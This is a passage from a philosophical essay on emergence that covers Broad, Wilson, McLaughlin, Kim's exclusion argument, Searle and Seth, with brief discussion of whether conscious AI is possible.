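C. D. Broad argued in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) that the actual world may contain laws of this sort. To predict what a whole will do, he pointed out, we need to know both how its parts behave separately and how their behavior combines. Two taps may each run at a known rate, but if they draw on the same pipe, less water may flow from each when both are open. Physicists had found one simple rule for combining forces that held for very different kinds of body, which is why someone who has never seen a clock could work out how it runs from a description of its springs and wheels.

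Chemists in 1925 had no such rule. Silver and chlorine, combined in the right way, always produce silver chloride, so in one sense the elements completely determine the compound. But as far as Broad knew, people could learn the properties of silver chloride only by studying samples of it, not by studying silver, chlorine or their other compounds. He called a property emergent if all wholes of a certain kind have it, but no one could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes.

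Broad used the term "trans-ordinal law" for a law that connects one level with the next. If living bodies form a level above chemical compounds, one such law might be that any body with a certain chemical makeup and structure can reproduce. By contrast, much about the beating of the heart might follow from the chemistry and mechanics of nonliving things.

To separate emergence from ignorance, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can see the structure of atoms and do any calculation. If chemistry is not emergent, the archangel could deduce from that structure that nitrogen and hydrogen form ammonia, and that ammonia dissolves in water. But Broad thought the archangel could not deduce how ammonia smells. It could predict only the changes ammonia causes in a person's nose and nerves, much as Mary in her black-and-white room could predict what happens in the brain of someone who sees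 red.

Broad saw nothing unscientific in trans-ordinal laws. Once people discover such a law, they can use it like any other to make predictions and suggest experiments. His theory also differs from Driesch's, which explained life by adding an entelechy to the organism. An emergentist about life adds only a law about how ordinary ingredients behave in certain arrangements.

Another emergentist, Samuel Alexander, wrote that people should accept emergent qualities with "natural piety" because nothing explains them. Critics considered this obscurantism, but every theory, including those in physics, has some basic laws that nothing further explains. A better objection is that emergentists might stop looking for an explanation too early, and the history of chemistry gives this some support.

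### Wilson's test

Broad's definition depends on what someone could deduce, but a failure to deduce something might reflect the reasoner's limits more than the way the world is. Wilson's *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) relies instead on causal powers, as did her account of realization.

An emergent feature must depend on a physical feature at the same time, as Paul's pain depends on brain state B. Wilson then compares their powers on that occasion:

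- A feature is weakly emergent if it has some but not all of the powers of its physical base, and no others.
- A feature is strongly emergent if it has at least one power that its base lacks.

Wilson thinks there would be no reason to regard pain as causally independent if it had exactly the powers of B. A pain with no powers would have no effects.

Wilson considers it plausible that the glider passes her test for weak emergence. She suggests counting degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to describe a system. To say where a glider is going, one needs its position, direction and stage in the four-step cycle, but not the history of every cell. This description leaves out detail that the rules for cells require. A glider in the four-rule version of the game would instead have a power that its cells did not get from the original rules.

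The objection that pain might have a feel beyond its powers applies here too. Wilson answers that the feel is one of pain's powers, because differences in how experiences feel affect what people do. For example, throbbing pain and stabbing pain lead Paul to give the dentist different descriptions. But Chalmers could say that the difference in Paul's brain states is enough to explain his words. Wilson's answer helps only if one already thinks that the feel has effects.

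### A naturalist's alternative to physicalism

Strongly emergent powers could satisfy most definitions of "natural." They would belong to ordinary physical things and appear whenever matter reached a certain organization, and people could discover their laws by experiment. They would not contradict the basic equations of physics, which, like Newton's, leave open how many kinds of force there are. An emergent force would be added to those equations, and physicists would detect it through motion that the known forces did not explain.

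Wilson cites the weak nuclear force as a precedent. Energy seemed to disappear in some radioactive decays, and physicists' eventual explanation included this new basic interaction. They were willing to posit a force on the basis of what happens in an atomic nucleus, which is complex. This is good evidence that scientists have no rule against new basic forces. It is weaker evidence about emergence, because the weak force also makes muons decay, and muons have no parts, so the force does not first appear at a certain level of complexity.

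Strong emergence conflicts most clearly with physicalism when the new power is mental. If Paul's pain had such a power, physicalism would be false, because the physical facts and laws would not account for everything his brain does. But a force that appeared only in living cells would be harder to classify. If physicists described it and it was not fundamentally mental, it would apparently count as physical by Wilson's definition.

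Chalmers's 1996 theory differs from strong emergence in this respect, because its psychophysical laws, which Broad would have called trans-ordinal, give experiences no effect on the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the theory as a variety of strong emergence, while Wilson excludes it because she requires emergent features to have effects. The difference matters more than how the theory is classified, because evidence about nerve cells could refute a theory of new mental powers but not a theory in which experiences have no effects.

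### Whether the new power is really new

Broad noticed that chemists could also describe silver chloride by saying that silver has always had a hidden property, which it shows only in the presence of chlorine. He thought the choice between the descriptions made little practical difference. But if every new power of a whole is a hidden power of its parts, nothing seems to count as strongly emergent by Wilson's test. Philosophers call this the collapse objection. In Paul's case, the objection is that if B produces a pain that can move his hand in a new way, then B had the power to move his hand in that way all along, by producing the pain.

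One reply is that B has the power only indirectly, just as a person who can hire a plumber can get a pipe mended without having the plumber's skill. Wilson also suggests assigning powers relative to forces. Relative to the forces that physicists now recognize, B cannot move Paul's hand in the new way. B has that power only if one also counts the new force, which acts when matter is organized in the right way.

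Critics doubt that emergentists can draw these distinctions without already assuming which features are emergent, and some would instead define emergence by what people can explain. But the power threatens physicalism however we describe it. Even if particles had the power all along, someone who knew everything particles do outside brains would not know what they do inside them. If particles exercised the power only by producing experience, it would not be physical in Wilson's sense.

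### How emergentism lost its best example

Quantum mechanics soon undermined Broad's examples from chemistry. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied it to two hydrogen atoms and showed why they form a molecule. Over the following decades, physicists and chemists explained many other bonds with the same basic equation they used for single atoms, without needing a special force for each compound.

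Brian McLaughlin's 1992 history, *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, argues that the movement collapsed because later scientists found no forces that arise only in chemical, living or thinking things. McLaughlin wrote that there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for such forces. He thought the emergentists' theory was coherent and that they had made no philosophical mistake. According to its abstract on PhilPapers, *The philosophical complaint against emergence* also holds that the theory is probably coherent, but doubts that Broad or McLaughlin showed that strong emergence is genuinely possible.

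*The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* (Hilbert and Sartenaer 2025) challenges McLaughlin's history. It finds hardly any writers of the period who thought that quantum mechanics threatened emergentism. In 1926 the entomologist William Morton Wheeler listed quantum theory among the signs that scientists were coming to recognize emergence. In 1933 the physicist Niels Bohr wrote that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that they cannot explain.

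On one account, philosophers brought down the early emergentist movement. Critics such as Stephen Pepper argued in 1926 that emergent features must either reduce to physical ones or be as separate from the physical as the mind is in dualism. The logical empiricists, including Carnap, wanted to unify the sciences and regarded talk of irreducible levels as bad metaphysics. Emergentism returned in the 1960s and 1970s, as logical empiricism lost influence.

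Hilbert and Sartenaer make a good case for why philosophers lost interest in emergentism, but they deliberately leave aside whether it is true. The success of quantum chemistry can be evidence against emergent chemical forces even if nobody in the 1930s gave it as a reason. That success also suggests that failing to deduce a property is weak evidence that it is emergent. They quote Ernest Nagel, who pointed out in 1952 that physicists could not treat the thermal properties of solids as sums of the properties of their parts under classical theory, but could do so under quantum theory, though the solids had not changed. Broad had allowed for this, writing that apparent emergence in the movements of matter might always be due to ignorance of its fine structure or to poor mathematics.

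But Heitler and London did not explain Broad's other example, the smell of ammonia, which no one can deduce from quantum chemistry. Broad thought that better mathematics could never fill this gap, and philosophers who believe in the hard problem still think so. The gap does not show that smells have powers of their own, because the archangel could still predict every movement of the person who smells the ammonia. Evidence for such a power would have to come from the person's movements.

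### Molecules, entangled particles and choices

Some philosophers of chemistry think that McLaughlin dismissed emergence in chemistry too soon. Ethanol and dimethyl ether are isomers, molecules made of the same atoms joined differently. Both have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, but at room temperature ethanol is a liquid and dimethyl ether is a gas. Eric Scerri's *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure* explains that because isomers contain the same particles, they have the same Hamiltonian, the expression for total energy that quantum mechanical calculations start from. Chemists therefore cannot strictly derive the isomers' different structures from it. In practice, they calculate with the nuclei held in fixed positions, which assumes the structure instead of deriving it.

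Hendry concludes that the molecule's structure may be strongly emergent, and that the molecule as a whole influences its own particles. A physicalist can answer that one equation often allows several outcomes. The law of gravity doesn't determine which orbit a satellite follows, because that depends on the launch. Likewise, which isomer is in a bottle depends on how it was made.

This does not fully solve the problem, because some molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms. The lowest-energy solution of the equation for the isolated molecule combines both forms, yet chemists always find one or the other. Scerri suggests that interactions with the surroundings may help to fix the structure. That would be a physical explanation, though its details depend on one interpretation of quantum mechanics. The question is still open, but Hendry's evidence is that nobody has derived the structure,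 and Broad had the same kind of evidence for silver chloride. A measured force that appears only in complete molecules would be much stronger evidence of emergence.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry*, someone might argue that chemical entities don't exist if chemistry can be reduced, whereas their emergence may be enough to support the view that they do. Weak emergentists also believe that molecules exist, so this belief doesn't require new forces.

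Quantum entanglement is the most striking candidate for emergence in physics. After two particles interact and move apart, measurements on them can agree in ways that separate descriptions of each particle can't explain. The states of the individual particles do not determine the state of the pair, so a whole is not always determined by its parts taken one by one. This is compatible with physicalism, which claims that the physical facts determine everything, because those facts need not all be about single particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that entanglement involves the values of familiar properties, such as spin, rather than a new kind of power. Still, entanglement is a reason to be less confident in rejecting strong emergence on the grounds that a whole obviously cannot exceed its parts.

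Scientists who study complex systems often speak of "top-down causation," frequently without making clear whether they mean weak or strong emergence. The physicist Robert Laughlin, writing about solids, and the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, writing about the mind, seem to mean the strong kind. Many physicists also call space and time emergent, because they expect a deeper theory to contain neither. This use of the term is closer to reduction, since the deeper theory would explain why the world appears to have space and time.

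Wilson thinks consciousness is weakly emergent. She rejects the argument about Mary because she thinks some physical facts about seeing red can be known only by people who have seen it. If so, Mary did not know all the physical facts. A physicalist can say this without contradiction, but must then give up the idea that any competent researcher can learn all the physical facts.

Free will is the only case Wilson thinks is probably strongly emergent. When people choose, it seems to them that prior events do not settle the choice. Benjamin Libet's experiments are the best-known scientific challenge to this impression. He asked people to move when they felt like it and to report when they had decided. A gradual rise in brain activity began before the reported time, and Libet inferred that the brain had started the movement unconsciously. Critics reply that people are poor at timing their own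 decisions, and that the early activity did not determine whether they would move. Studies since 2012 have also raised doubts about whether this activity helps produce movements at all.

Even if Libet's critics are right, that doesn't help Wilson much, because a conscious decision can come at the right time and cause the movement while being entirely physical. Evidence for a strongly emergent choice would have to come from nerve cells whose firing violates closure, and we cannot detect such a violation from the feeling of choosing freely.

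### Kim's argument

Without such evidence, many philosophers prefer weak emergence. Jaegwon Kim argued that this position is unstable, because a higher-level feature that does not reduce to its base would cause nothing that the base does not already cause. His argument resembles the causal argument for physicalism, but it also challenges physicalists who deny that pain is identical with a brain state.

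Suppose Paul's pain makes him decide to phone the dentist. Call the brain state on which the decision depends C:

1. The pain depends on brain state B, and the decision depends on C. Whenever C occurs, so does the decision.
2. By causal closure, C has a sufficient physical cause. Suppose it is B.
3. B therefore produces C, and C is enough for the decision, so B is enough to produce the decision.
4. But the pain also caused the decision, and the pain is not identical with B.
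5. So the decision has two complete causes, like a window that two rocks hit at the same moment.

The same holds if the pain directly causes a physical effect, such as the movement of Paul's hand. It would hold for everything anyone does because of a pain, a belief or a wish, and Kim thought it incredible that all these effects have two complete causes. If B is the real cause, the pain is redundant, but if the pain does something that B and other physical causes do not, closure is false.

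Every way out requires denying one of six claims:

| Claim | Who denies it |
|---|---|
| Pains depend on physical states at the same time | Substance dualists |
| Pains are real | Eliminativists |
| Pains have effects | Epiphenomenalists |
| Pains are distinct from physical states | Reductive physicalists |
| Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause | Strong emergentists |
| Effects do not regularly have two complete causes | Weak emergentists |

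Kim denied that mental states are distinct from physical ones. In later work he was less sure that this was true of the feel of experience, and he expressed some sympathy for the view that this feel has no effects.

His argument doesn't seem to depend on anything special about minds. If it is sound, hearts and hurricanes are also redundant as causes unless they are identical with arrangements of particles. A reductive physicalist can accept this and say that a heart is such an arrangement, so it pumps blood because the arrangement does. It is harder to identify pain with one kind of arrangement if creatures as different as people and octopuses can feel it.

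### Causes that fit their effects

The weak emergentist replies that pain and B are not like two rocks. In Wilson's version, each power of the pain is also a power of B, so only one power is at work when Paul decides to phone. She compares this with a plane touching a runway with its wheels. The plane and its wheels both touch the runway, but nobody worries that it has been touched twice. In *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, Karen Bennett compares this reply with a related one open to weak emergentists, and argues that its advantages come with more drawbacks than they seem to.

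The reply explains how both can be causes, but a critic may still ask why anyone should mention the pain. Stephen Yablo answers that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including everything that made the difference and nothing that did not. His example is a pigeon that pecks at every shade of red. When it pecks at a crimson tile, the cause is that the tile is red. That the tile is crimson is too specific, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red, and that it is colored is too general, because the pigeon ignores green tiles. Paul's pain likewise leaves out the details of B that made no difference to his decision.

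This is a good account of why people explain what Paul did by mentioning his pain. It also shows how a feature can be a better explanation than its base despite having fewer powers. Kim's followers can object that the account concerns only the choice of explanation. When the crimson tile is in front of the pigeon, light of that exact shade reaches its eyes and causes its response, leaving nothing further for redness to cause.

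A weak emergentist can accept this, since on that view redness has no causal powers beyond those of the specific shade. The tile is red because it is crimson, and being crimson is one way of being red. But the comparison with pain holds only if being in state B is one way of being in pain, which the dualist denies. Some physicalists also doubt that mental states are related to brain states as colors are to shades.

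Proportionality cannot settle this. Suppose Chalmers's 1996 theory is true, and laws of nature connect pain with B and with many similar brain states. Paul would still have phoned if one of those other states had occurred instead of B, and he would not have phoned if he had not been in pain. Pain would be as proportional to the call as it is under physicalism, although on Chalmers's theory only the brain states produce the call. So Yablo's account answers Kim only if we also have reason to think that pain is nothing over and above the brain states that realize it.

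### Denying closure

Strong emergentists answer Kim more directly. They say that B is not enough to produce Paul's decision, because the pain contributes something of its own. On this view, the decision has one complete cause, which includes the pain, so there is no redundancy to explain.

Wilson argues that an emergentist cannot keep closure by letting pain cause decisions but nothing physical. Paul's decision depends on brain state C. If physical causes were enough to produce C, they would also be enough to produce the decision, and the pain would again be redundant. So if the pain affects his decision, it must also affect his brain.

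This reply is consistent and avoids every difficulty about double causes, but it conflicts with whatever evidence there is for closure. That evidence is mostly indirect, as Cucu's complaint about research on voluntary action suggests, but it is more than emergentists can offer against closure. Kim's argument leaves strong emergence possible, but it implies that anyone who holds that mental states do something no physical state does should expect physiologists to find bodily events without sufficient physical causes.

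### Searle's biological naturalism

John Searle claimed to avoid this choice. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he called his position biological naturalism, the view that brain processes cause conscious states, which are themselves features of the brain, much as digestion is a feature of the stomach. He held that these states are also irreducible, because they exist only when someone experiences them. Chalmers and others replied that believing a physical brain has irreducible, subjective features is property dualism.

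Searle answered that property dualists treat consciousness as something over and above the brain, while he treats it as a condition the brain is in. He thought its irreducibility had no deep consequences. When scientists reduced heat to the motion of molecules, they set aside how heat feels and used the word for what causes the feeling. They cannot do the same with pain, because the feeling is what people are interested in. In his view, this is a fact about how people define words and does not show that pain is something extra in the world.

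Searle also denied that consciousness has powers of its own. He distinguished features like liquidity, which the interactions of a thing's parts explain, from features that could do things those interactions could not explain. He said consciousness is emergent only in the way liquidity is. It is therefore not strongly emergent by Wilson's test. If it has only some of the powers of the brain process, it is weakly emergent, and Searle is closer to nonreductive physicalism than he wanted to be. If it has exactly the same powers, it is hard to see why it is not identical to that process.

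But Searle also accepted that zombies are logically possible. If they are possible in the sense that matters to physicalism, then pain, on his view, is an extra feature that adds no causal powers. His answer separates him from dualists who give the mind special powers, but not from Chalmers in 1996, who did not. O'Connor and Wong (2015), in *Notes to Emergent Properties*, remark that Searle's exact view is hard to determine. He could escape the charge by saying that zombies are conceivable but impossible, which would effectively make him an a posteriori physicalist.

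### Seth on life and consciousness

In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a different biological naturalism, arguing that consciousness depends on being alive. The brain constantly predicts the signals it receives from the senses and from inside the body, and it uses these predictions to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive. Seth thinks experience is rooted in this regulation, which extends down to the metabolism of individual cells. He doubts that running the right program could be enough for consciousness, so he thinks conscious AI is unlikely along current lines of development, though more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

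Seth's claim is about which physical features matter for consciousness, whereas Searle's is about whether consciousness reduces to them. A physicalist can say that pain is a kind of regulation that only living things carry out. A dualist can say that a law of nature connects such regulation with pain, although this would conflict with Chalmers's view that what a system is made of makes no difference to its consciousness. Biologists could therefore confirm that consciousness requires life without deciding between physicalism and dualism. Seth is sympathetic to physicalism and does not propose that living matter has powers beyond its chemistry.

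His work also includes a way of measuring emergence, which he applied in a 2010 paper to a computer model of a flock of birds. The flock counts as emergent to the extent that the individual birds' movements help predict what it will do and its own past improves the prediction further. Neuroscientists could apply the same measure to a pattern of brain activity and the cells that produce it. A high score would show that the pattern is useful to study, but not that it is strongly emergent, because the simulated flock scores above zero even though the program fixes everything each bird does.
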